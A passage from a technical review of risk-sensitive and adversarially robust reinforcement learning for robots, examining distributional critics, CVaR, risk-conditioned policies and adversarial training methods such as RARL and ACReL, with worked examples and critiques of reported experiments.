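A distributional critic predicts how returns vary in its training data, not how uncertain its predictions are. Suppose the data contain one attempt at action A, which earned 100, and 1,000 attempts at action B, of which 900 earned 100 and the rest earned 0. Quantile regression puts every quantile for A at 100, so the CVaR of A at 0.2 is 100, while that of B is 50. The agent therefore prefers A, although a single attempt is very little evidence. A neural network may smooth these estimates, but the loss does not train it to predict a wider distribution where data are scarce. This is why O-RAAC and CODAC need separate mechanisms to keep the policy near the data.

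If the designer varies the simulator during training, the critic's distribution includes some uncertainty about the model, but the critic may still combine the steps incorrectly. Suppose the critic's only input on the warehouse floor is the number of trips remaining. Its target for the first trip adds that trip's reward to a prediction for the other nine, and the prediction is the same whether the first trip succeeded or failed. The resulting distribution is the one for a floor redrawn before each trip, with a CVaR of 59 per trip instead of 30. Adding the history to the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, fixes this.

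Ensembles measure something closer to epistemic uncertainty. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions where they have plenty of data and different ones elsewhere. But the spread of their predictions also depends on the networks' design and training, so it is only a proxy for the probability that a prediction is wrong. If all the recorded trips took place on a dry floor, every network may wrongly predict good grip on a wet one, and the spread will be small despite the error.

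Small ensembles also represent unlikely models poorly. With five equally weighted networks, for example, lowering α below 0.2 does not change the CVaR of their means. Tests of 1R2R suggest the proxy is still useful, since training became unstable on some datasets when Rigter and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single network.

### When the true model is missing

An adversary that reweights models can't raise the probability of one the designer left out. Suppose the fast route really succeeds on only 10% of trips, so its mean is 10. The CVaR of the two model means is still 30 at α = 0.2, and lowering α can't reduce it further.

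Collecting data doesn't solve this problem. If one of the robot's first ten trips succeeds, the agent becomes almost certain that model 2 is right, because that result is far more likely under model 2 than under model 1. It then confidently estimates 30 and has almost no uncertainty left for the risk measure to act on.

A broad prior gives little immediate protection against an unlikely model, but it lets the agent discover that model if it is true. If the engineers give the third model, which is the true one, a prior probability of 0.001, CVaR at 0.2 can initially raise this to at most 0.005, so the model has little effect on the first decision. After 50 trips with five successes, however, its probability is about 0.63.

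Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this kind of correction with a hopper whose true mass and friction were far from the values the designer considered likely. After each episode on the target robot, they updated the distribution over simulators and retrained the policy. The hopper could move forward without falling after five episodes and had a good policy after 11. Ordinary TRPO, trained from scratch on the target robot, needed more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level. The method sampled candidate parameters evenly across their range, because samples from the original distribution would rarely have come near the true values. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that this sampling becomes computationally demanding as the number of uncertain parameters grows.

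They also trained a policy at α = 0.1 with the torso mass fixed at 6 while the friction, damping and inertia still varied. It still worked across a broad range of masses, possibly because changing the mass affects the hopper's movement in some of the same ways as changing the other parameters. When the mass also varied in training, the policy was even more robust.

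## Policies that take the risk level as an input

An engineer who trains a robot at α = 0.1 and finds it too cautious has to train it again at a higher α. A risk-conditioned policy avoids this retraining. It is a single network that takes α as an input alongside the robot's observations, so an operator can change the robot's caution after training.

### Training one network for every level

The main example is *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, in which Choi and four co-authors extended DSAC. Naver Labs, the company that developed the method, trains these policies in a simulator of a wheeled robot with a range sensor. Training repeats four steps:

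1. At the start of an episode, draw α at random between 0 and 1 and keep it until the episode ends. The actor receives α together with the history of observations.
2. Store every step in a memory. When updating the networks on a stored step, either reuse the α of its episode or draw a new one.
3. Train the critic for that α. The next action a′ comes from the actor at the same α, so the target is r + γZ(s′, a′, α).
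4. Train the actor to choose actions for which the average of the critic's quantiles between 0 and α is high.

Drawing a new α in step 2 is valid because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on α. Schubert and colleagues object that training across many risk levels greatly increases the amount of experience an agent needs. Redrawing α reduces the amount needed, since one recorded step can train the network at any level, but cautious and bold policies still visit different states.

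The critic needs α as an input as much as the actor does. Suppose a robot at the entrance to an aisle can either turn back for a guaranteed return of 40 or enter. Inside, it chooses between the earlier bold action (100 with probability 0.9, otherwise −100) and the safe one (always 50). At α = 0.2, the best plan is to enter and take the safe action.

| Critic used at α = 0.2 | CVaR predicted for entering | Robot's choice |
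|---|---|---|
| Trained for all levels, with α as an input | 50 | enter |
| Trained for all levels, without α as an input | 5 | turn back |
| Trained for the mean only | 0 | turn back |

In the second row, the critic's prediction mixes the returns of all the policies. If α is uniform, 60% of them take the bold action, so the critic predicts a 6% chance of −100 even though the cautious policy never takes that risk.

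Drawing α uniformly also gives the policy little training at very low values. Only 1% of episodes have an α below 0.01, where the critic relies on its least accurate quantiles. Drawing α log-uniformly between 0.01 and 1 would put half of the episodes below 0.1.

A network may also change its behaviour gradually where it should switch abruptly. The robot in the aisle should switch from bold to safe at α = 0.4, where both actions have a CVaR of 50. If the network changes gradually and picks each action half the time at that level, its CVaR is only 31.

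### Results on wheeled and legged robots

Choi and colleagues report better safety and performance than their baselines in navigation tasks where the robot sees only part of its surroundings, and they also tested the method on a real robot. They measured collisions and reward at several values of α, but not success rates. A robot that hardly moves can also have few collisions, so collision counts alone don't show that a robot drives carefully.

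In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, and counted how often it did not move when commanded to. They used a version of PPO whose critic predicts quantiles of the return. The algorithm draws a risk parameter along with each speed command, reweights the quantiles accordingly, and uses the resulting state values to judge the robot's actions. The main version uses the Wang measure, which can give extra weight to good outcomes as well as bad ones. The worst tenth of outcomes gets 59% of the weight at the most cautious training setting and 0.3% at the most risk-seeking one.

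In simulation, caution made the robot follow speed commands less closely, but it also reduced the number of episodes that ended early and usually raised the return. A version with CVaR had the lowest return of the variants tested, perhaps because CVaR ignores most of the distribution. Each variant had only one training run, so part of the difference may be chance.

They then commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second. The table converts their percentages into numbers of attempts. The percentages imply eight attempts per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one, although the paper's text gives the reverse.

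| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot could not climb the higher step at any setting. Caution clearly worked there, because the robot refused six times out of seven and so avoided most of the failures. On the lower step, the neutral setting had the most failures and the risk-seeking setting had the fewest. Eight attempts are too few to establish that order, but the results do not suggest that more cautious settings steadily reduce failures. Hesitation can itself make a robot fail on a step that it would clear with more force.

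A policy that takes a single number as its risk input can only cover one family of measures, such as CVaR at different levels. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that can adapt to many different risk measures. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), their method uses a separate network that proposes varied measures during training and learns a compact representation of each. Yoo and colleagues report that their model often beats its baselines, especially when training requires exploration but evaluation favours caution. This is probably because measures that favour risk lead the agent to states that a purely cautious learner would never visit. The 2026 paper applies the same idea to language models, so that one fine-tuned model can serve several attitudes to risk.

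### Why reading a trained critic at a new level is different

A quantile critic trained for the mean predicts quantiles of the return if the agent takes one action and then follows the policy it was trained with. Without the conditioning, the agent can still average the worst quarter of these quantiles at deployment and choose the action with the highest result, but this can misjudge the risk because its later actions may differ from that policy. In the last row of the aisle table, the critic's predictions are based on the robot taking the bold action once inside, so the robot turns back to avoid a risk that it would not have taken.

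If the objective is expected return and the critic is accurate, choosing the action the critic rates highest in every state never produces a worse policy, but this guarantee does not hold for CVaR. The cautious actions chosen under CVaR may also lead the agent into states that rarely occurred in training, where the critic is unreliable.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a critic for mean return in a simulator where a boat has to avoid obstacles and vortices that its sensors can't detect. They then chose actions by CVaR at several levels, testing each on 150 layouts per difficulty. In the easiest setting, the boat reached its goal in 92.7% of runs at α = 1, 92.0% at 0.75, 54.7% at 0.5 and 30.7% at 0.25. In the hardest setting, the success rate fell from 73.3% at α = 1 to 17.3% at 0.25.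 Most of the failures at 0.25 were collisions or departures from the permitted area, so choosing actions at this more cautious level made the boat less safe.

Discounting may contribute to this. If every route has a predicted CVaR of −100 and γ = 0.99, waiting one step without penalty raises the score to −99. This score is calculated as if the boat will set off on the next step, but at that step waiting again scores higher. While the boat waits, the current can carry it into an obstacle. In the easiest setting, successful trips took 83 seconds on average at α = 0.25 and 35 at α = 1, which fits this explanation.

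Zhang and colleagues instead blame CVaR for discarding the upper quantiles. Their test can't separate the two causes because it didn't include a policy trained at α = 0.25.

Their own method draws a new random weighting of the quantiles for every decision during training. But the randomness fades, and after 500,000 steps it affects only about 1% of the weight. The final critic therefore evaluates an almost risk-neutral policy, and at α = 0.25 the method succeeded in only 9% to 11% of runs.

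At deployment, Zhang and colleagues let an adversary reweight the predicted quantiles within a KL limit of 0.005. This is EVaR at a level of exp(−0.005), or about 0.995. For normally distributed returns, it puts the score 0.1 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.27 for CVaR at 0.25. In the hardest setting, this rule succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 82.7% when the same critic maximised the mean. The difference is six runs out of 150, so the experiment gives little evidence that this slight caution helped.

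The same problem affects Schubert and colleagues' test of the best α for crossing lava in different winds. They computed one value function for a light south wind and used it for every α, so the results don't show how policies trained at each α would have performed.

### Rules that change the level during an episode

With a fixed α, a drone is as cautious in open space as it is between obstacles. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) instead adjusts α to the spread of the predicted return. The paper's small quadcopter has four laser sensors, so it misses obstacles between the beams. At each step, the algorithm computes V, the average squared distance of the lower half of the quantiles from the median, and lowers α when V rises.

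The update adds up changes in V over time, but the sum depends only on the first and last values. With the settings in the paper, the rule reduces to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − V₀ − c)),

where V₀ is the value of V from which the rule starts and c is a constant set by the initial weights. The rule therefore has no memory of how V changed in between. It also depends on the unit of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies V by 100.

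Liu and colleagues drew a new α for each training episode, but their critic doesn't receive α as an input, so their method resembles the one in the second row of the aisle table. They tested it in 100 simulated environments at each of three obstacle counts. The table gives the results with 12 obstacles.

| α | Success | Collision | Neither | Mean flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
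| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Collisions fell steadily as α fell, but success was highest at intermediate levels because the most cautious drone often ran out of time. The adaptive rule had about as few collisions as α = 0.1 but reached the goal more often. Its three-point lead over the best fixed level is well within the error of a 100-flight test. Liu and colleagues also report an advantage in real flights.

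Zhang and colleagues later tested the rule on their own version of the drone task, with 300 environments. The drone succeeded in 68.7% of flights with the rule and 70.2% with the best fixed risk level, and the collision rates were almost equal. On the boat task with a risk-neutral critic, the rule did worse than maximising the mean return. The benefit of the rule therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the critic was trained.

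Other systems set the risk level from simpler signals. *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) makes the boat more cautious as it approaches an obstacle. In the same comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this rule succeeded about as often as the mean objective on the boat and less often than the best fixed level on the drone. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) switches a walking robot's policy according to the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the predicted return.

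All these signals fail if the danger is absent from the critic's training data. Schubert and colleagues therefore base their rule, automatic risk adaptation (ARA), on novelty. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the states the agent visits. The second network's error u is usually small in familiar states and larger in new ones. ARA divides u by its running average, then sets α = exp(−u). A state with an average error gets an α of 0.37, and one with three times the average gets 0.05.

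The experiments used the rule throughout training, with five runs per method. On a four-legged robot with varying mass and friction, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than with a risk-neutral agent or any fixed risk level. On a one-legged hopper, it only matched the best fixed level. On a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, ARA eventually failed a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as the agents with fixed cautious levels, although two of the fixed levels had a higher return.

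However, ARA can get stuck at a low α, because a cautious agent doesn't explore and new states therefore stay new. Schubert and colleagues saw this in some runs on the four-legged robot when its mass and friction didn't vary. The formula for α also matters. With α = 1 − u, the agent trained on the robot with varying mass and friction hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps.

CVaR may also fail to reflect novelty. Where a critic has little data, it may predict the same value for every quantile, as in the earlier example of an action tried only once. CVaR then equals the mean at every α, so lowering α has no effect in the states where ARA is meant to make the policy cautious. An ensemble of critics would produce a spread of predictions in those states, so lowering α would change the CVaR.

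Zeng and Dixit instead let the robot choose its risk level by trial and error. After trying each of its policies, the robot repeatedly runs whichever has the highest upper confidence bound, which is the average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. They tested three policies on a real four-legged Unitree Go2, with 15 runs per policy on a ramp and on artificial grass that hid soft cones. They then tested the selection method in separate runs.

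| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass | Final share of choices on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Mean | 30% | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

(Several of these success rates are impossible with exactly 15 runs, so they must be approximate.) On the ramp, the method settled on α = 0.25, the best policy, within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that most often kept the robot on its feet. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method does not account for the risk of execution, because it selects for average training reward. It also has to try unsuitable policies on the real robot before rejecting them.

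### What the network has to remember

Godbout and Durand prove that no single policy can be best for every α if its only inputs are the state and the running risk level. In their coin-toss example, the running risk level is the same in three cases that require different actions. A risk-conditioned network keeps the initial α as its input, so it can choose a different action in each case. The theorem doesn't limit such a network if it also receives the full history, including rewards.

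A network that receives only the current state and the initial α can still choose suboptimal actions, because the best action may depend on the rewards already collected. Choi and colleagues give their actor the history of observations, which solves this problem only if those rewards can be inferred from it. Adding the running return to the input would be enough.

Even with the right inputs, DSAC can learn the wrong policy, because its training rule applies α anew in every state and can push the actor away from the action that is best for the whole episode. One remedy is to condition the network on b, the return still needed to reach a threshold. The same network could then work for every risk level, with α determining only the initial threshold.

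Changing α during an episode creates a further mismatch. If α was constant within each training episode, the critic's estimates at α = 1 are for an agent that stays risk-neutral. A drone that is in the open but will become cautious near obstacles may then misjudge a cluttered route. Varying α within training episodes would let the critic learn the effect of later changes, provided it also receives the signal that drives them. If the rule replaces the initial α with the running risk level, the network again can't distinguish the three cases in the coin toss, and the theorem applies in full.

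### Checking the setting before use

Schneider and colleagues write that the field still needs procedures for evaluating risk sensitivity. One basic test, which follows from the definition of CVaR, is to run the trained network at several values of α, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and calculate the CVaR of each set of returns at each of those levels. The returns from the run at 0.1 should have the highest CVaR at level 0.1, and likewise for the other values. If every value gives the same results in a task that should require different behaviour, the network has probably learned to ignore α.

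If another input does better at the desired level, the designer can use that input. For example, when Ma and colleagues trained Ant on CVaR at 0.1, the policy had a worse tail than policies trained with milder objectives, which this test would have shown. The designer should use new episodes for the final estimate, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If a rule changes α online, the designer has to test the network and the rule together, since no single α describes the resulting policy.

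An engineer needs 299 independent runs without a fall to show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of runs. Eight runs without a fall only rule out a probability above 31% at the same confidence level. Physical tests can confirm that the risk setting changes the robot's behaviour, but evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from simulation.

The simulations should also include altered conditions. Zeng and Dixit tested policies at five levels of α, and one trained for the mean, in eight environments that differed from the training environment. Lower levels of α did better in four, including those with delayed commands and rough ground. The policy at α = 0.25 was best with altered friction and with outdated observations, while the one trained for the mean was best with altered motor gains and on a slope. Testing only in the training environment would not have shown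 these differences.

The sign convention of the risk setting also needs checking. In Schneider and colleagues' formula, a positive Wang parameter makes the robot cautious, but their hardware table labels +1.5 as risk-seeking. An operator who relied on the wrong convention would get the boldest behaviour when asking for the safest. A few trials with a step too high for the robot to climb would reveal the mistake.

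## Training against an explicit adversary

The adversary behind CVaR needs no training, because averaging the returns from a policy's worst α fraction of episodes gives the same score as facing that adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trains an adversary, a second neural network that pushes the robot while it learns. The method is based on the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference amounts to a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands well-aimed forces should therefore also cope with wrong values for friction or mass.

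### Two policies with opposite rewards

At each time step, the robot's policy and the adversary's policy both observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The simulator applies both actions and produces a reward r. The robot receives r and the adversary receives −r. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Start both policies with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the robot's policy for several iterations with TRPO, the algorithm that EPOpt also uses.
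3. Hold the robot's policy fixed and improve the adversary in the same way, using the reward −r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policies settle.

The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. On a one-legged hopper it pushes the foot, and on a two-legged walker it pushes both feet. Pinto and colleagues also suggest giving the adversary powers that the robot lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction. The adversary can learn subtle attacks. When a cart is moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would do less harm because the cart could slow down.

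"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares 50 policies per task trained with RARL to 50 trained with TRPO alone. In the undisturbed simulator, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on the walker, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for TRPO. On the hopper and a swimming robot, TRPO's best policy was about 1% better. RARL policies also kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction changed at test time.

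### Why a force limit is not a risk level

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise the same objective as EPOpt, the CVaR of the mean return across possible simulators. They argue that an adversary trained to lower the return will produce episodes from the low-return tail, and that a stronger adversary will produce episodes from further down that tail. The designer therefore sets the adversary's maximum force instead of α, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

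This argument is informal because a quantile requires a probability distribution, and RARL doesn't specify how likely any simulator or push is. Even if the designer knows these probabilities, a force limit need not match any α. Suppose one sideways gust hits a robot in each episode, and its force is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1 newton. The robot receives a reward of 100 if it stays up and 0 if it falls. A gust of more than 3 newtons knocks it over when it stands, and one of more than 4 newtons when it crouches. Now suppose an adversary chooses the gust instead, up to a limit of 3.5 newtons.

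| Posture | Chance of a fall in ordinary gusts | Mean return | Return against the adversary | α with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.27% | 99.73 | 0 | 0.0027 or less |
| Crouching | 0.006% | 99.994 | 100 | none |

The adversary knocks the standing robot over every time, no matter how rare such gusts are. It can never knock over the crouching robot, which scores slightly higher against the adversary than its ordinary mean. CVaR can't exceed the mean at any α, so if the robot learns to crouch during training, the same force limit no longer corresponds to any risk level.

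Designers find by trial and error how strong the adversary can be. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes adjusting the adversary's strength until the learner gets enough adversarial training but can still reach its usual performance.

### What the adversary adds and what it costs

A force adversary can produce outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal model, which CVaR can't do at any α. For example, the adversary can make a walker stumble on a flat floor by pushing its foot as the foot lands. This matters most in simulators with little or no randomness.

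The protection from adversarial training depends on which attack the designer chose. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers to balance a two-link pendulum on a cart while an adversary pushed the upper link, then tested them with nine combinations of link masses. Their method had the lowest average cost in eight. In the ninth, which paired a heavy upper link with a light lower one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary sometimes replaced the controller's actions.

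The designer also has to train a second network, and the two networks may never settle. Suppose one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it, so the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each round moves them 0.5% further from the equilibrium, and after 100 rounds they are 64% further away. Taking turns stops this growth, but the players then circle the equilibrium without reaching it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that RARL's gradient updates can be unstable even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs.

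### Two causes of over-conservatism

A minimax policy may be too cautious because the designer allowed perturbations that will never occur. Even with perfect training, the policy would then give up return to guard against them. Limiting the disturbance separately at each time step makes this likely, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's best choice is almost always the strongest disturbance allowed, as *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. If an engineer sets the limit to cover one hard shove, the adversary can shove that hard at every step. A lower limit reduces the caution but leaves the policy unprepared for the one hard shove.

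Even when the limit is reasonable, an adversary can ruin training by keeping the learner in states from which it learns nothing. A walker that falls over at the start of every episode collects data about lying on the ground and hardly any about walking. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), a simulated driver earned no reward if the adversary was active from the beginning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots a walker's states from 50,000 steps of adversarial training, and in many of them the walker was barely moving, with its torso low and tilted. The resulting policy may look over-cautious even though a better one exists for the same limit, so the remedy is to change the training rather than the limit.

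Lee and Lee's experiment helps separate the two causes, because their method and RARL used the same force limit. Their adversary maximises the controller's total cost divided by the total squared force. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. On the two-link pendulum, with a constant test force of 4, the average cost was 2.63 with their method and 5.13 with RARL. Their controller fell in 8% of episodes, while those trained with RARL and the other main baselines fell in at least 54%. Even a controller trained with random pushes did better than RARL at test forces up to 2. On an easier single pendulum, their method and RARL did not clearly differ across 20 training runs.

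The limit can't explain the gap on the two-link pendulum, and the adversary's reward may explain only part of it, since the update schedules also differed. RARL updated its two policies in alternating blocks of ten episodes, whereas Lee and Lee's method updated both at every step.

If the permitted set contains a condition in which every policy fails, the minimax objective doesn't reward improvement in any other condition. Suppose a robot earns 0 on an icy slope whatever it does, and currently earns 20 on gravel, where a good policy could earn 90. A zero-sum adversary always chooses the slope, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and raising the return on gravel from 20 to 90 leaves the objective unchanged.

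Huang and colleagues address this by training a third policy, an oracle, to earn as much as possible in whatever conditions the adversary has created. The adversary then maximises

c · (−robot's return) + (1 − c) · (oracle's return),

where c is between 0 and 1. At c = 0.5, the icy slope is worth 0 to the adversary and the gravel is worth −10 + 45 = 35, so it chooses the gravel. Once the robot earns 90 there, the gravel is worth 0 as well and the adversary has to look for other conditions the robot hasn't mastered. At c = 1, this is the ordinary worst-case objective. Huang and colleagues report more stable training and better robustness in robot control and highway merging, but the method depends on how well the oracle learns.

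### An adversary with a CVaR budget

ACReL, Godbout and colleagues' method, gives a learned adversary the budget from the CVaR equivalence, so the adversary's strength corresponds to a known α. After the agent chooses an action, the adversary sees the nominal next-state probabilities and its remaining budget η, and reweights the probabilities within that budget. The agent then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. As in the coin game, the budget becomes η/δ, where δ is the factor by which the adversary multiplied the probability of the state that occurred.

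Suppose a robot beside a pool of lava has a 0.025 chance of slipping into it, and the adversary has a budget of 25, which lets it raise this chance to 0.625. If it does so and the robot slips, the budget falls to 1 and the adversary can do nothing more. If the robot doesn't slip, the adversary has multiplied the chance of that outcome by 0.375/0.975 ≈ 0.385, so the budget rises to 65. With a budget of 100, the adversary could make the slip certain and have a budget of 2.5 left.

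Both players optimise an ordinary mean return, so standard algorithms can train them. At the game's equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Godbout and colleagues state that the agent's policy at this equilibrium has the highest CVaR at α = 1/η.

The result extends to approximate equilibria. If the agent's policy earns within ε of the equilibrium value against the strongest adversary that the budget allows, its CVaR is within ε of the best possible, because its return against that adversary equals its CVaR. A good return against the adversary from training doesn't establish this, because that adversary may have learned poorly.

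### The lava-grid test

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a grid with a pool of lava between the start and the goal. The agent earns 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava, and loses 0.035 per step for up to 40 steps. With probability 0.1, it makes a random move. The shortest route runs along the edge of the lava. Godbout and colleagues compared ACReL with an implicit quantile network that chose actions by CVaR, using α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, which correspond to budgets of 1, 25 and 100. They trained each method ten times per level, with different random seeds.

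With both methods, the routes moved further from the lava as α fell. At α = 0.04, ACReL's routes were closer than the baseline's to the one Godbout and colleagues computed as optimal. At the other two levels, both methods were slightly too cautious. Some runs failed because the agent walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out:

| Method | Failures at α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
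| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Quantile network, 5 million steps | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Quantile network, 10 million steps | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The difference was clearest at α = 0.01 after 5 million steps, and it shrank when the quantile network trained for longer. At α = 1, the adversary can't change anything, so the difference comes from the underlying learning algorithms. The counts leave out runs in which the agent learned to walk straight into the lava. Training for 5 million steps took about three hours with ACReL and one hour with the quantile network.

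Godbout and colleagues compared routes but didn't report the CVaR of the returns, and they computed the optimal routes with Chow and colleagues' recursion, which can select the wrong policy. Their test therefore shows that a learned adversary with a CVaR budget can produce sensible cautious behaviour, but it doesn't show how close the policies came to the highest possible CVaR.

The adversary was most active near the start, which is next to the lava. Away from the lava, it made slips less likely than normal. Godbout and colleagues suggest it did this to recover budget for later. But the adversary can't raise its budget on average, as the coin game showed, so imperfect training may be a better explanation.

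### What the guarantees require

ACReL's adversary must be able to read and change the probability of every possible next state. This is easy on a small grid, but a typical robot simulator computes the next state from equations of motion and doesn't provide these probabilities. A designer could add random gusts with a known distribution and let the adversary change that distribution, but the policy would then be robust only to changes in the gusts. Even on the lava grid, early attempts to give the adversary all the next-state probabilities failed, so Godbout and colleagues gave it the agent's position, the remaining budget and the probabilities of the four moves instead.

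The equilibrium result also fails for some randomised policies, because the adversary can't change the agent's own random choices. In Hau and colleagues' single-decision example, the best CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, which the agent gets by always refusing the gamble. If ACReL's adversary also controls the starting state, the agent does best in the game by gambling a tenth of the time, which guarantees it a mean return of 4. But this policy has a CVaR of −1.4, which is worse than always refusing. The problem also applies in practice, since the lava experiments used randomised policies and rewarded unpredictability during training.

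Godbout and colleagues assume smooth, convex rewards and transition functions in their proof that training converges. They conclude that the mean return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, but the standard theorem for a maximising agent needs the reverse. For example, x² − y² + 3xy is convex in x and concave in y. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, a player who chooses x to maximise the function can guarantee only −1, while a player who chooses y to minimise it can only keep it down to 1. The value therefore depends on who plays first, although the paper derives from its assumption that it does not.

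Correcting the direction wouldn't make the proof apply to neural networks. Huang and colleagues explain that with neural networks, the return is generally neither concave in the agent's parameters nor convex in the adversary's. The link between the adversary's budget and α doesn't depend on this concave-convex assumption, but without it, training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

### Hybrids of risk and adversarial training

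Two other methods add a measure of risk to RARL, but neither optimises CVaR. RARARL, from Pan and colleagues, trains a cautious driver against an adversary that seeks risk. Both use ten value estimates and treat the variance of these estimates as risk. The driver scores an action by

Q(s, a) − λ · Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q₁₀(s, a)],

where Q is the estimated return. The adversary adds the variance to its own score instead of subtracting it. The variance measures disagreement between the estimates, so a gamble gets no penalty if all ten networks agree on its mean return.

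In a racing simulator, the adversary controls the car for one step after every ten steps by the driver. The adversary becomes active only after 550,000 steps, when the driver can already drive. Progress along the track earns a small reward, and crashing or getting stuck earns −2.5. The table gives the average penalty per episode.

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained adversary |
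|---|---|---|---|
| One value network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| The same, with the risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| The same, with the risk term (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In tests against a trained adversary, the risk term helped far more when the driver had trained with an adversary than when it had trained with random disturbances. However, the figures average the best results and have no error bars, so they may overstate typical performance. Pan and colleagues switch the risk term off in testing and choose actions by the average of the ten estimates. The benefit must therefore come from what the driver experienced in training rather than from avoiding uncertain actions during the test.

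RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, makes the adversary less destructive when the robot is already close to failure. The adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) is a weighted sum of warning signs in the state. For the walker, one of these signs is how far the torso is below a height of 1.2. At a height of 1.0, this term is 0.2 before weighting, so the adversary loses reward for keeping the robot low. The adversary's aim is no longer the exact opposite of the robot's, and R(s) has no connection with the worst α fraction of episodes.

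The designer has to choose the warning signs and thresholds for each robot, and these choices can have unintended effects. For example, the walker's warning signs include moving faster than 2, although its task is to run. This may give the adversary another incentive to slow the robot down, even when it is running well.

In one walker experiment, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher returns than leaving them unchanged, while strengthening them gave the worst results. This supports the idea that an adversary can destroy the learning signal. The full method also penalises disagreement between the two critics of soft actor-critic, so its results don't isolate the effect of the adversary's reward.

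Wu and colleagues then froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. RACER had the highest mean return in all four tasks, but with only five training runs per method, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence was strongest on the walker, where RACER scored 300 (standard deviation 47) and RARL scored 258 (standard deviation 50), a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. On the hopper, RACER scored 190 with a standard deviation of 191.

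## What comparisons between the two approaches show

Few experiments train one policy on a tail objective and another against an adversary, then test both on the same altered task. Most papers compare a new method with ordinary training or with others of its own kind. Two experiments from earlier sections included both approaches, but neither changed the environment after training. On the lava grid, ACReL and a quantile network learned similar routes, and on the HIV treatment task, 1R2R and the adversarially trained RAMBO had almost equal tail scores. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) tested both approaches under changed physics. This is too little evidence to rank the two approaches overall, so the results are more useful when considered separately for each threat.

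### What a fair test needs

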